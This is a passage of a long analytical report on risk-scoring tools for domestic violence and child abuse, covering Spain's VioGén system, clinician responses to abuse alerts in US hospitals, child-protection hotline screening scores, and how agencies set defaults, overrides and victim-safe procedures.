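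The fall is large enough to take seriously, but who reports could also have affected it. If more women come forward after a first or less serious incident, the share of cases with a repeat attack will fall even if the police prevent nothing. For example, if 40 of 100 cases involve a repeat attack, adding 167 milder cases with none lowers the rate from 40% to 15%. That would require many extra cases with very few repeat attacks, so increased reporting probably does not explain the whole fall, though it could explain some of it. Women whom the police let down the first time may also not report a second attack, which would lower the recorded rate further.

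Over the same years, Spain also began using its 2004 law on violence against women, specialist courts, protection orders and tracking devices, which may have contributed to the fall. Even if police protection caused most of the fall, it might have worked nearly as well if officers had chosen whom to protect without risk scores. Juanjo Medina, a researcher at the University of Seville who has studied VioGén, considers its effectiveness unclear.

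Catalonia and the Basque Country did not adopt VioGén, so they could have provided a comparison. It would be imperfect because they have their own police forces and procedures, but if repeat attacks fell as much there, the algorithm would explain less of the fall elsewhere in Spain. Without that comparison, the figures are consistent with either a large benefit or a fairly small one.

### Checklists without a formula

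The realistic alternative to VioGén is the officer's own judgement, and results from England are not encouraging. In the Manchester data that Grogger and colleagues analysed, officers graded cases themselves after asking the DASH questions, and they missed most of the cases that led to reported violence.

Turner, Medina and Brown reached a similar conclusion in *Dashing Hopes?* (2019), which used records from a large British police force. Officers' grades predicted later abuse weakly at best, and the answers on the form added little even when the researchers used a statistical model to combine them. The second finding matters more for automating DASH, because a formula has to rely on bad answers if victims are too frightened to answer or officers rush the questions. VioGén has the same weakness. One Spanish woman, Luz, told The New York Times that she repeatedly got low ratings because she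 knew the officers and was ashamed to tell them what had happened. Her rating rose to extreme after she worked with a specialist lawyer.

DASH has lost official support but is still in use. The College of Policing developed another form for frontline officers that puts more emphasis on controlling behaviour. In 2025 Jess Phillips, the safeguarding minister, told the BBC that she thought DASH did not work, but that services would have to make the best of it until she could replace it. British politicians have also taken an interest in VioGén, the Spanish system. A parliamentary committee on women and equality visited it in May 2026, according to Spain's interior ministry.

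New Zealand has tried to improve the judgement by involving more people. In its multi-agency triage, police and other services review reports of family violence together, share what they know and agree on a rating. That should help with cases like Hemid's, where the school knew something the police did not. But the ratings worked poorly for some groups of people, so involving several agencies does not guarantee that errors will be spread evenly. The agencies may all have little information about the same families, or share the same assumptions about them.

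### How judges use police scores

In Spain, police send the risk rating to the judge and prosecutor. The police file always includes the rating and the full list of indicators, each marked yes, no or don't know by the officer. The software adds a warning to cases of "special relevance", which it classes as potentially lethal, and recommends further assessment through the court. It adds similar warnings to cases involving children at risk or men with a record of violence against other women.

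The list of answers may be more useful to a judge than the risk level, because a low rating with twelve "don't know" answers is very different from a low rating with none.

The Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), a manual for officers, states that the assessment helps professionals but never proves the reported facts. Judges do not always treat it so cautiously. The day after her interview, Escarraman went to court with a swollen black eye to ask for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the VioGén rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to properly assess the danger and protect her.

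The judge was supposed to check the police assessment, but instead used it as a reason to refuse a court order. Under the current rules, if no court order is in force in a low-risk case, police have 90 days between reassessments instead of 60, and they can close the case once they have contacted the woman, reassessed her and judged another attack unlikely. A judge who refuses an order because the rating is low therefore also reduces the follow-up that might have shown that the rating was wrong.

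A restraining order does not necessarily make up for a low risk score. Hemid obtained an order a few days after the January attack, but family and friends said her husband largely ignored it. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, he was told that the police would do nothing because her score was low. Eight of the women killed in 2026 had a restraining order in force when they died.

After the first assessment, police send the court a new report only when the risk rating rises. This directs judges' attention to growing danger, but a judge who looks at the case months later may not know that the rating has fallen. That could hurt a man whose original rating was too high.

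Courts could rely less on the police rating if they had enough specialists to make their own assessments. In *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026), a senior prosecutor for violence against women called VioGén 2 a "good" tool, but the units that assess victims were overloaded in some places and did not exist in others. If these units are meant to carry out the further assessments, some of the victims who receive the software's most serious warnings may wait a long time for one.

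### Madrid's request and the next protocol

Madrid's regional government, a political opponent of the national one, publicly asked for a review of the assessment protocols in March 2026 because three of the last four women killed in the region had a low rating (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). It asked again in October, more urgently. According to its figures, four of the eight women killed in the previous year had a low rating, and 132 of the region's 12,851 active cases, or 1%, were at high or extreme risk (Gacetín Madrid, *El Gobierno de Ayuso reclama al de Sánchez la "revisión urgente"*, 2026).

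The four deaths are weak evidence about the ratings, because more than four in five active cases nationally have a low rating and some of the other four women may not have been in VioGén at all.

The 1% matches the national figure, but it describes only the cases open on one day. Police reassess a high rating every week, so women may not keep it for long. If one new case in ten started at high and stayed there for a month, and the average case remained open for a year, only about 0.8% of active cases would be at high risk at any time. The figure also leaves out the separate warning for potentially lethal cases. Elia gives 14,037 of these "cases of special relevance" in October 2026, more than thirteen times the number at high or extreme risk. Most of them must be rated lower, presumably medium, and police have to ask prosecutors for a tracking device in those cases too.

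Madrid could still be right that the threshold is too high. Comparing how often women at each risk level suffer serious new attacks would show whether it is. If the rate at medium risk is close to the rate at high risk, many medium-risk women should be moved up, but they would also need officers to protect them. Raising Madrid's share from 1% to 5% would mean checking on about 640 men frequently instead of 132, and the regional government complains that Spain has only one officer for every 100 cases.

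The interior ministry is already preparing a new protocol with new risk factors after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings, according to *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026). By early December 2026 the ministry was a caretaker ministry, so the next government will have to put the protocol into use.

Studying the killings is a sensible start, because the forms may well have missed something that these cases share. But a factor helps with prediction only if it is more common in these cases than in the other 107,000. If, for example, the man was intensely jealous in 80% of the killings and 60% of the other cases, a "yes" on jealousy would multiply the odds of a killing by only 1.33. The ministry can make this comparison for any proposed factor that officers already record. For other factors, it would have to go back to a sample of women who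 survived and ask them the same questions.

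## How clinicians respond to computer flags for abuse

Spanish police must act on VioGén's risk level, but a doctor who gets a computer alert about possible abuse can usually dismiss it and may not even notice it. Most of the direct evidence on how clinicians respond comes from child abuse alerts in American emergency departments. These alerts follow fixed rules and do not calculate a risk score, so clinicians might respond differently to a machine-learned prediction.

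Hospitals have a strong reason to try computer alerts for abuse. *Barriers to Adoption of a Child-Abuse Clinical Decision Support System* (Peterson, Yealy and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which clinicians had seen 20% to 25% of physically abused children before their diagnosis and missed the abuse.

### Alerts for child abuse

The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, a large hospital network, built the system that researchers have studied most. A nurse answers a short set of questions about the child, and a worrying answer sends an alert to the treating doctor. Some other entries in the record, such as certain diagnoses, also trigger the alert. It directs the doctor to an "order set", a ready-made list of the tests that the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends for a child of that age with that injury.

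*Integration of physical abuse clinical decision support at 2 general emergency departments* (2019) compared the care of children under two before and after the network introduced the alerts. The number of children identified with suspicious injuries rose from 10 to 44. The share of these children who received the recommended evaluation fell from 70% to 50%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The number fully evaluated rose from seven to 22, but the number not fully evaluated also rose, from three to 22. The paper's explanation is that the additional children had less serious injuries, which staff had previously missed. About half of the clinicians (52%) said that an alert had changed their decisions.

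Results were mixed when two other hospital systems adopted versions of the alerts (Feldstein, Barata and colleagues, 2023, *Disseminating child abuse clinical decision support among commercial electronic health records*).

| | University of Wisconsin | Northwell Health (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Children seen while the alerts were running | 11,397 | 47,953 |
| Share of children flagged | 3.5% | 1.7% |
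| Share of flagged children reported to child protective services | 17% | 8.8% |
| Recommended evaluation followed, before the alerts | 80% | 33% |
| Recommended evaluation followed, with the alerts | 75% | 50% |
| Clinicians who wanted to keep the system | 81% | 3% |

The two rows on evaluation cover only children with particular injuries, such as a fracture before the first birthday, and neither change was statistically significant.

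In Wisconsin, the share of all children whom staff reported rose from 0.6% to 0.9% (p = 0.03). This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Between the two periods, a general paediatrician and a physician assistant had replaced the hospital's specialist child abuse paediatrician. The researchers did not measure how many of the reports led to a finding of abuse. The alerts may have led staff to report more abused children, more families in which nothing was wrong, or both.

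The alert prompted clinicians to consider abuse, and an X-ray or a conversation with the nurse may have settled the question, so the table doesn't show that they dismissed 83% of the flags in Wisconsin and 91% at Northwell. The 17% and 8.8% may also overstate the alerts' influence. In Wisconsin, a doctor triggered an alert by ordering a full set of skeletal X-rays for a child under five without using the order set. Doctors often order these X-rays because they already suspect abuse, so in some cases that suspicion probably led to both the flag and the report.

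Clinicians did not assume that a child without an alert was safe. In Wisconsin, about three in ten of the children reported had not triggered one.

### Why Northwell's clinicians rejected the alerts

Clinicians at the two systems had given similar answers in a survey before the alerts began. Just over 70% were looking forward to the alerts. About half thought they did too little to check for abuse, and only one of the 39 respondents thought colleagues did too much.

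Part of the later difference had technical causes. Northwell's software could not show the alert until the doctor started writing a note, which was often after the examination. One clinician wanted it earlier, "so I can think to look for other more specific signs of abuse." The alert did not interrupt the doctor's work or link to the order set. The software also could not combine a child's age with the reason for the visit, so nurses had to pick a special entry such as "bruise <1 yr" instead of "bruise". If a nurse picked the ordinary entry, the child probably never triggered an alert.

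But better software might not have been enough. After the alerts began, 71% of the Northwell respondents disagreed with the recommended tests, though none of them had raised this objection in several earlier meetings. They rarely used order sets, and they used this one only 23 times in ten months. Some also appeared to distrust child protective services, and may not have welcomed a prompt to consider a report that they expected to harm the family.

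The change in opinion may be smaller than it looks, because different people may have answered the two surveys. Only 22% of Northwell's clinicians responded before the launch, compared with 67% afterwards. The first survey may have overrepresented those who were keenest on the project.

A large number of false positives probably did not put the clinicians off. In the first survey, respondents at both sites said that about one in 50 skeletal X-ray surveys should reveal an unexpected fracture to justify the risk of doing them. By the threshold rule, finding one hidden fracture is then worth about 49 X-ray surveys that find nothing. The clinicians might have required much stronger evidence before reporting a family, but the questionnaire did not include a similar question about reporting.

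### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see too many alerts start to dismiss them unread or stop noticing them, a problem known as alert fatigue. In February 2020 Peterson and colleagues surveyed clinicians in the Pittsburgh network's 19 general emergency departments, most of which had used the child abuse alerts for several years. Some complained of "pop-up fatigue", and one wrote that pop-ups had "destroyed medicine".

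The child abuse alert can have contributed very little to this. The 19 departments had 196 clinicians and saw about 30,000 children under 13 a year. In *Implementation of routine electronic health record-based child abuse screening*, another study of general emergency departments, nurses screened 68% of eligible children, and 1.9% of the screens were positive. At those rates, the nurses' questions would produce about 390 alerts a year in the 19 departments, or two per clinician, and other triggers would add some more.

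Such a rare alert is easy to forget, and 27 of the 71 clinicians whose answers were complete enough to analyse could not recall ever seeing one. Forty-nine did not know that a lightbulb beside a patient's name meant that the child had triggered the system. The 44 who remembered an alert mostly took it seriously, and 30 of them said they always asked the child's nurse for details. These are self-reports from about a third of the clinicians, and those who ignore alerts may have been less likely to answer the survey.

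Designers disagree about whether an alert should interrupt clinicians. Feldstein and colleagues cite a consensus statement that calls interruptive alerts a critical part of a child abuse system, and they think the lack of them contributed to Northwell's poor results. A South Carolina project on partner violence instead used an alert that left the rest of the screen usable, so that nobody would have to dismiss it unread. The alert reminded staff once a year to screen each patient. AHRQ, the US government agency that funded the work, describes this design in *Use of EHR-Embedded Tools to Improve Screening for Intimate Partner Violence*. The project covered women aged 18 to 49 at fifteen primary care clinics (Lenert and Rheingold, 2023). Lenert and colleagues found a clear rise in screening in the trial already described, though the private questionnaire may have helped as much as the alert.

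Each design could suit its purpose. A doctor can ask a routine question at any point in an appointment, but a warning about an injured baby has to arrive before the family leaves, and preferably before the examination. Doctors can tolerate an interruption that happens twice a year. In the earlier example with a 5% base rate, however, the partner violence model marked 29% of patients, and doctors would soon be closing a pop-up that appeared that often by reflex.

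Alerts can also fail to appear. *What We Can Learn From Failure* (2020) describes an alert meant to protect children at risk of abuse or further abuse. Its specificity was 100%, but it appeared in only 45 of 323 cases, a sensitivity of 13.9%. A clinician who relied on it would have missed most of the children it was meant to identify. In a review of four studies of the Pittsburgh system and its variants, the Duke Center for Child and Family Policy (2023) found that the alerts seldom appeared and did not make doctors follow the guidelines more often. Doctors already followed them in 70% to 80% of cases, which left limited room for improvement, although the figure at Northwell was only 33%.

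Indirect evidence from another clinical task suggests that clinicians' responses also depend on the setting. In a randomised trial, alerts predicting kidney injury in hospitalised children led intensive care staff to do more screening tests, but had no such effect on general wards. The alerts did not make kidney injury less common or less severe in either setting.

### Doubt about what to do next

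Of the 71 clinicians in the Pittsburgh survey, 60 expressed some uncertainty about recognising abuse, and 46 were unsure which tests to order. More than half (38 of 70) said that the lack of a social worker or other support was a barrier. Only 11 named the length of the evaluation as a barrier, although lack of time is an obvious explanation for ignoring a flag.

An alert with a list of tests deals with only part of this. A doctor can use it to decide what to order, but still has to interview the parents and judge whether their story fits the injury. Several respondents wanted to consult a child abuse specialist while the patient was still in the department. They did not know that the network already had a 24-hour telephone line for this. The network has since publicised the number, which required no change to the alert and may turn out to be one of the more useful results of the survey.

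Twenty-two percent of respondents felt that the alert and order set limited their ability to make independent decisions. One did not use order sets because he wanted to "use my brain". Only three of 66 disagreed with the recommended tests, so most of those who felt constrained were not objecting to the medical advice. They may have disliked being told what to do, which would be closer to algorithm aversion than to a reasoned decision to override the alert.

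Child abuse flags also have legal consequences. Every US state has a reporting law, so a doctor who looks into a flag and begins to suspect abuse may have to report the family. Only seven of the 71 respondents said the prospect of testifying in court was a barrier. Peterson and colleagues found this encouraging, because earlier research had linked time spent in court with a failure to report suspected abuse. But clinicians may be reluctant to admit, even in an anonymous survey, that they would avoid protecting a child for this reason.

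The fear of wrongly accusing a family conflicts with the fear of missing a child's abuse. Daniel Lindberg, an emergency physician in Colorado, describes both in an interview for *Using AI to Find Red Flags for Physical Abuse of Children* (Harden, 2026). He says one of the scariest things for him is learning that he missed a warning sign in a child he saw a few days earlier. He also says that many infants with skull fractures have not been abused, and that reporting all of them could do more harm than good.

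With partner violence, clinicians more often fear giving offence. *Making the invisible visible* (2022), the US National Institutes of Health's summary of its grant for the Boston model, lists doctors' lack of awareness and their fear of offending the patient and her partner among the obstacles to detection. Doctors in clinics for American veterans had similar difficulties with paper-based screening. They lacked training and time, and felt uncomfortable raising the subject or deciding what help to offer.

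A computer flag could make a conversation about abuse easier to start, because a doctor who would not raise the subject on a hunch could point to the flag. It could also make the conversation worse if the patient has not chosen to disclose anything. Gu and colleagues cite research in which intrusion and a loss of control over disclosure made victims less willing to seek help.

There is little evidence on how survivors see the Boston tool itself. Bharti Khurana, the radiologist who leads the project, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI & Preventing Domestic Violence* that she has learned from patients that it "gives them empowerment". She has an obvious stake in how the tool is received, and the page does not include how many patients she spoke to or whether any had been flagged.

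### Newer models and their use with patients

It is unclear whether clinicians have used the Boston model. NIH's *Researchers develop AI tool to predict patients at risk* (2026) reported in March that the team "plans" to build a tool that gives real-time risk estimates inside the medical record. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation says the project's software is already in use in Brigham and Women's emergency rooms and nearby primary care clinics. The NIH account is closer to the source and agrees with the researchers' own article, though the repost may refer to a limited pilot or an earlier version. No results appear to have been published on how often clinicians act on the model's flags, or on what happens to referrals when they do.

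The project's published lead times come from running the model on old records, and no provider identified anyone earlier as a result. Mass General Brigham nevertheless writes that the tool "has enabled healthcare providers" to identify patients up to four years earlier.

Clinicians may also misjudge how often a flag is right. NIH states that the model "performed accurately 88% of the time", but the 0.88 is its AUC. A doctor who took the sentence at face value might expect 88 of every 100 flagged patients to be victims, when in the earlier example with a 5% base rate about 12 were. That misunderstanding could lead to automation bias at first, and then to the doctor giving up on the tool after a run of patients who say that nothing is wrong.

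An explanation might help a doctor judge an individual flag, but the most accurate version of the model can give only a limited one. For the version that uses structured data, Gu and colleagues can list the factors that raised a score, such as frequent scans of the arms. For the versions that read clinical notes, they can show which type of note mattered but not which words, so a doctor would have to open the note and guess. They suggest that the list of factors could help clinicians assess cases, but they did not test this with clinicians.

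Poor understanding was already a problem with earlier tools. Only four of the 22 studies that Hui and colleagues reviewed dealt with adoption. One of those found that nurses and doctors had little idea how a model had been developed or how to use it in their work.

Software that reads notes for signs of child abuse is still being tested. *Developing and Testing the Usability of a Novel Child Abuse Clinical Decision Support System* (Thomas, Asnes and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype from Yale that warns emergency clinicians when a baby's notes mention a high-risk injury. Lindberg's team is now testing a tool, developed with colleagues at Yale, on records of more than 100,000 past visits by babies under one in Colorado. If a doctor typed that a nine-month-old had a bruise on the soft part of the cheek, a live version could prompt the doctor to consider abuse. In an earlier test in Connecticut,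 the tool was 93% accurate in flagging such injuries.

That 93% measures whether the software correctly found the injury in the notes, and is weak evidence of how often the injury was due to abuse. The distinction could affect how doctors respond. They can check a flag that reads "bruise on the cheek, nine months old" in seconds by looking at the child, then judge for themselves what the bruise means, but they can't check "73% risk of abuse" that way. The Colorado study will count how many flagged children clinicians had missed and how many they later reported, but because it uses old records, it cannot show whether a prompt would have changed their minds.

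### Learning when to trust a flag

The emergency department studies neither confirm nor refute the earlier guess that hospital staff may rely too heavily on alerts, because none recorded which flags were wrong. A doctor who followed a flag may have been right to do so or may have deferred to it too readily.

The Pittsburgh survey does show that doctors can also produce false positives. One case described a 13-day-old with bleeding on the surface of the eye. Staff had clearly documented the bleeding at birth, so the baby needed no abuse evaluation, but 26 of the 71 respondents said one was needed. In two other cases, a two-month-old with a bruised torso and a four-month-old with a cut inside the mouth, more than 90% correctly said an evaluation was needed. The respondents knew the survey was about abuse, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be on a busy shift. Still, a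 hospital that relies on doctors to filter out false alarms should not assume they will catch most of them.

Researchers could easily adapt a survey like this to test for automation bias. They could show a randomly chosen half of the respondents a false alert on the baby with the eye injury, and any increase above 26 in 71 would show how far the alert misled them. They could also remove the alert from the case of the bruised baby to test whether clinicians overlook abuse that the computer hasn't flagged.

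Results from medical imaging will apply only partly to abuse flags, because doctors who read scans can learn from their mistakes. When software marks a possible fracture on an X-ray, a senior colleague can look at the same image that afternoon, and a follow-up scan may confirm or rule out the fracture within weeks. A doctor who sees enough such cases can work out where the software tends to go wrong.

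Clinicians rarely find out for certain whether a suspicion of abuse was correct. If a doctor reports a family and the agency finds no maltreatment, the child may have been safe, or the investigator may have lacked proof. If the doctor sends the family home, another hospital may treat the next injury. A patient who denies partner violence may be telling the truth, or may disclose it to someone else two years later. Skeletal X-rays are a partial exception because they can reveal old fractures the same day, but the absence of fractures does not rule out abuse.

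Most flags are also probably wrong. Harden reports that emergency departments see about 16 cases of abuse per 10,000 visits, presumably visits by children. If 1.9% of children screen positive, there are 190 flags per 10,000 visits, so at most about one flag in twelve is correct. A clinician who gets two alerts a year would then see a correct one about every six years, and might not find out that it was correct. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the 16 cases probably leave out abuse that nobody recognised.

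Individual doctors are therefore unlikely to learn much from experience about when to trust the alerts. A hospital can learn faster by pooling cases. The Pittsburgh network already does some of this, through feedback from each department's medical director and a call every two months in which staff from across the network discuss examples. If those discussions cover children whose abuse was missed but not flagged children who turned out to be safe, doctors will learn to follow every flag.

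## Placing the score in the decision

If professionals learn little from experience about when a score is wrong, the procedure for using it has to protect people from both false positives and missed victims. Agencies choose, for example, who sees the score and whether a high score automatically triggers any action. Most of the evidence comes from child protection hotlines, and few studies changed one choice while keeping the others fixed.

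### Who sees the score, and when

Grimon and Mills report that in Larimer County the supervisor usually looked up the score and read it aloud, so everyone with a say in the decision heard it together. In Northampton County, the score went to supervisors. If only the supervisor sees the score, the worker can form an opinion without it, and the supervisor can compare that opinion with the score. But the worker may know a fact that shows the score is wrong, so the supervisor has to ask the worker before relying on it.

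When teams see the score matters for a similar reason. If people judge a case before seeing the score, it cannot influence their first judgement, but they may then defend that judgement. The Douglas teams worked this way and rarely changed their minds. Larimer's teams heard the whole allegation and then the score before discussing the report. By the time they heard the score, they knew why the caller was worried, but nobody had committed to a decision. This seems a sensible compromise, although the comparison with Douglas does not prove it.

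Allegheny's screeners record a first judgement, apparently before they run the tool, by rating the level of risk and the severity of the threat to the child, each from 1 to 3. The two ratings are then multiplied. A 2018 study summarised by Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) found that screeners' decisions followed these ratings more closely than the tool's score. The screeners may have been stubborn, or their ratings may have reflected the current allegation better than the score did. In either case, an agency that records both the ratings and the score can ask a second person to review the reports where they conflict.

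### Optional use and defaults

Agencies often make the score optional at first, because staff accept it more easily and remain clearly responsible for the decision. In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, team leaders consulted the score for roughly three quarters of the children discussed in morning sessions. Use rose over time, but the tool's effects faded. Haim and Vaithianathan see a dilemma, because an optional tool ends up changing nothing unless the agency backs it with a rule. They suggest investigating every high-scoring report unless the team gives a reason not to. Larimer's score is a partial counterexample, because it still seems to have reduced harm despite being optional.

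Others fear that staff will defer to a score even when no rule requires it. *Routinized Deference*, an analysis of national records from 2010 to 2023, found that the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by about 15% after counties adopted screening tools. The number of investigations did not rise, and each took about a week longer. The paper suggests that workers under time pressure start from the algorithm's recommendation and only check it for exceptions. But county records cannot show how any worker reached a decision, and more cautious investigators would also take longer and confirm maltreatment less often.

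A default to investigate at high scores guards against missed victims, because a busy or inattentive worker will investigate rather than close the report. It also makes false positives harder to undo, because someone has to act to stop the visit. In Allegheny, the share of discretionary reports that staff investigated was about 2 percentage points higher in 2019–2021 than before the tool was introduced. Most of the rise came from reports under the high-risk default, according to the 2023 evaluation published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The evaluators could not fully separate the tool's effect from that of policy changes or the pandemic.

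*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) provides the best evidence that such a default can help children. It compares children just above a threshold for default investigation, apparently Allegheny's, with children just below it, who should be otherwise similar. In the next two months, the children above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive health care. The benefit seems to have come from the investigation itself, not from removing children. Investigations also made it more likely that a parent would go to jail, which may protect some children and harm others.

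These results apply to families near the threshold over a short period. A default also adds little where staff find the endangered children without it, as Larimer's teams apparently did once they could see the score.

A rule that closes low-scoring reports spares families a visit, but a worker who suspects that the model has missed a victim has to argue against the default. Allegheny's minimum age of seven limits this risk, presumably because older children can describe what is happening and teachers see them regularly.

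The 2023 evaluation's findings on closed reports are somewhat reassuring. After a report was closed, the chance that a new report would lead to services within 180 days was 2.7 percentage points lower than before the tool, and fewer than 1% of the children were removed from home. But these figures cover all closed reports, including those without the low-risk default. For much of the period, the pandemic also kept children away from the teachers who might have reported them.

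### Rules for overriding

A default does not prevent overrides, even when they need approval. Allegheny's staff agreed with the high-risk default in only 61% of cases between December 2016 and November 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The 2018 study put the override rate at about a quarter, perhaps because it covered an earlier period.

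De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer for their decisions were less prone to automation bias. Requiring approval or a written reason makes people think, but if the requirement applies only to overrides, it can also push staff towards the score, as some Allegheny workers found. An agency could avoid this by asking for a one-line explanation on every report with a default, whichever way the decision goes.

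Some rules allow overrides in only one direction. Spanish police, for example, can raise VioGén's risk level but not lower it. In a hypothetical example, a hotline receives 1,000 reports, 100 of them about abused children, and a model marks 200 reports as high risk, including 50 about abused children. If staff may only remove marks, they close 75 of the 150 false positives, but also 10 of the 50 marked reports about abused children. If they may only add marks, they find 25 of the 50 abused children the model missed, but also investigate 80 of the other 750 families.

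| Overrides allowed | Abused children investigated | Abused children missed | Needless investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Upward only | 75 | 25 | 230 |
| Downward only | 40 | 60 | 75 |
| Both | 65 | 35 | 155 |

The upward-only rule finds 10 more abused children than allowing changes in both directions, but it adds 75 needless investigations. An agency should therefore choose it only if it would accept 7.5 needless investigations for each additional child found. The agency also needs staff for 305 investigations instead of 220. Without enough staff, every investigation will start later, including those of the children in most danger.

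Women's refuges in New Zealand went further and dropped their formula, which rated a woman's risk mainly by how many kinds of abuse she had experienced. Thorburn and Arathoon explain in *What Risk Data from 500 Clients Tells Us* (2023) that a woman without children would probably get a lower rating, however dangerous her partner was, because fewer of the questions applied to her. Staff could override the rating in theory but had little room to record why a particular threat mattered. Since late 2022, they have rated the whole pattern of one abuser's behaviour and whether it is getting worse.

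The criticism of simple counting is convincing, but Thorburn and Arathoon do not report whether the new ratings predict violence better. The Manchester officers' grades also show that judgement without a formula can do badly.

### One worker or a team

A team can catch errors that one person would miss, because somebody may remember the family or question a hasty reading of the score. Haim and Vaithianathan think group discussion makes automation bias less of a concern. In Larimer, the score narrowed some gaps between groups of children more when larger teams used it. Harm also seemed to fall more with larger teams, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Grimon and Mills caution that team size may not have been random, and they could not compare teams with individuals.

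Allegheny's hotline makes more than 80 decisions a day, so having a team of five spend ten minutes on each would take about 67 hours of staff time every day. It would take less time for one worker to handle most reports and for a team to discuss those where the worker's judgement differs from the score. This would miss cases where both are wrong, so the team should also review a few cases where they agree.

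### Whether investigators see the score

Allegheny withholds the score from investigators to avoid biasing them, the Associated Press (2017) reported soon after the tool's launch. An investigator who knows that a family scored 20 might see neglect in an untidy kitchen. Withholding the score also keeps the visit's findings independent of the model.

The separation is not perfect, because an investigator sent to look into a trivial complaint can guess that the family scored high. In Larimer, investigators could have found the score in the team's notes, although Grimon and Mills heard of nobody who did. Withholding the score can also withhold history that an investigator needs for safety, such as a relative's past violence, but the agency can pass on that history separately.

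### Matching the response to the evidence

Much of the difficulty with false positives arises when agencies respond heavily to a weak signal. They usually have milder options. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says its tool helps staff choose among a formal investigation, services or referrals, and less intrusive support. Keo explains that most US states have at least two tracks for reports, with investigations for more serious cases and a non-investigative response for families at low to moderate risk.

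The choice of track can have lasting consequences. In Haim and Vaithianathan's county, a formal investigation must end in a finding. If the caseworker confirms the allegation, the person responsible usually goes on a state register, which can bar them from certain jobs. The informal track requires no finding. A model that moves doubtful cases from the formal to the informal track can therefore reduce the harm of false positives even if staff visit just as many families.

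A reasonable scale might look like this:

| Response | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Information or an offer of help | The score alone, provided that refusing has no consequences |
| A second look at the file or a call back to the reporter | The score alone |
| Investigation | An allegation that meets the legal definition, with the score as support |
| Removal of a child | Direct evidence of present danger, gathered without relying on the score |

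The condition in the first row is easy to break. The offer is no longer voluntary if a worker treats a refusal as suspicious, or if the refusal later becomes an input to the model.

Evidence is independent only if the score does not already include it. Suppose a score puts the chance of serious abuse at 15%, and an investigator finds an injury that is ten times as common among abused children as among others. The chance rises to about 64%. But if the investigator only rereads the old reports that produced the score, the chance should stay at 15%, however alarming they look. Larimer's tool made counting the same evidence twice less likely by leaving out the current allegation, so the team could weigh the allegation as new evidence. Grimon and Mills think this deliberately narrow design may have helped the workers and the model complement each other.

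### Offering information to every patient

A hospital can avoid singling anyone out by telling every patient where to get help with an abusive relationship. Patients don't have to disclose abuse to get this information, and it also reaches victims whom the model would miss, such as the 135 in the earlier example.

Speaking with every patient need not take more time either. Two minutes with each of 10,000 patients comes to about 333 hours, while ten minutes with each of the 2,930 marked patients comes to about 488 hours.

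But information alone may not change much. In the large American screening trial mentioned earlier, led by Joanne Klevens, one group of women received a list of local services without being asked about abuse. A year later, their quality of life was no better than that of women who had received nothing, and they were no more likely to have contacted a service for victims. Most of the women were presumably not being abused, which would have made a small benefit hard to detect, but the result gives little reason to expect much from a list.

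The two approaches can work together. Every patient hears the same short message, and the score determines only who is offered more time with a specialist. A patient flagged by mistake then loses a few minutes, and a victim the model misses still gets the information.

### One patient, from score to conversation

Suppose a 34-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a broken forearm, her third visit in a year. Her husband is with her. The hospital uses a model like the one Gu and colleagues built, with the higher threshold from the earlier example. In that example, the model marked 580 of 10,000 patients, of whom 158 were victims. The woman's score is above the threshold, so the chance she is a victim is about 27%. Gu and colleagues want such a score to prompt a conversation, but they have not tested a procedure for it, so the steps below are a proposal.

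The alert goes to the social worker on duty, or to a trained nurse at night. It appears in a private work list, not on the bedside screen, where the patient's husband could read it. At this threshold, a department with 10,000 patients a year would get between one and two alerts a day, few enough for one person to read properly. Alerting the treating doctor too might be faster, but it would show the label to someone who may not need it.

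The next step is to see her alone. The safest way is a rule that every adult patient spends part of the visit without companions, for example during the X-ray, so that her husband can't infer anything from the separation. If she needs an interpreter, the hospital provides one instead of asking a relative to interpret.

The hospital also has to protect her privacy after she leaves. Among the 500 refuge clients whom Thorburn and Arathoon describe, 35% had a partner who went through their private messages, and 56% said the violence had got worse when they took steps towards separation or safety. Refuge clients have probably suffered more severe abuse than most victims in a hospital, but staff can't tell in advance which patients are in the same position. The hospital should therefore send no text, email or leaflet unless she asks for it and says how to contact her safely.

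The social worker might begin, "We talk to all our patients about relationships, because they can affect health. You don't have to tell me anything." She might then offer the number of a support service and the use of a hospital phone. The opening is honest only if the hospital does speak to everyone. If the woman asks whether something in her file prompted the visit, the social worker should tell her that software flagged a pattern of injuries and that it is often wrong.

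Before inviting a woman to say more, the social worker explains what staff would have to report, such as danger to a child. A mother may reasonably fear that disclosure will lead to an investigation of her own parenting. If she learns about the duty to report only after she has spoken, she has lost the chance to decide whether to take that risk.

The medical record contains the injury, the treatment and a note, entered for every patient, that staff offered information about relationships. The score and the alert go into a separate, restricted log used to check the system. If the woman discloses abuse, the social worker asks what she wants recorded, because a careful note might help her in court but endanger her if her husband sees it. Staff also keep any mention of abuse off the discharge papers, the bill and the part of the record that patients can open online.

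This separation also has a technical reason. Gu and colleagues' most accurate model uses clinical notes as input, including those by social workers. If a note mentions the alert or the conversation, the model may raise her score at her next visit because of its own earlier alert.

If she declines, her treatment continues as before and nobody asks again during that visit. Staff may find this hard, because if half of the marked victims deny abuse, as in the earlier example, about 16% of the marked women who say no are victims. That is a good reason to make sure she knows how to come back, but pressing her could make her avoid the hospital. The system should suppress further alerts for a set period unless she has a new injury. Evidence that a child is in danger would still have to go to child protection, whatever she decides.

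### What the screen shows

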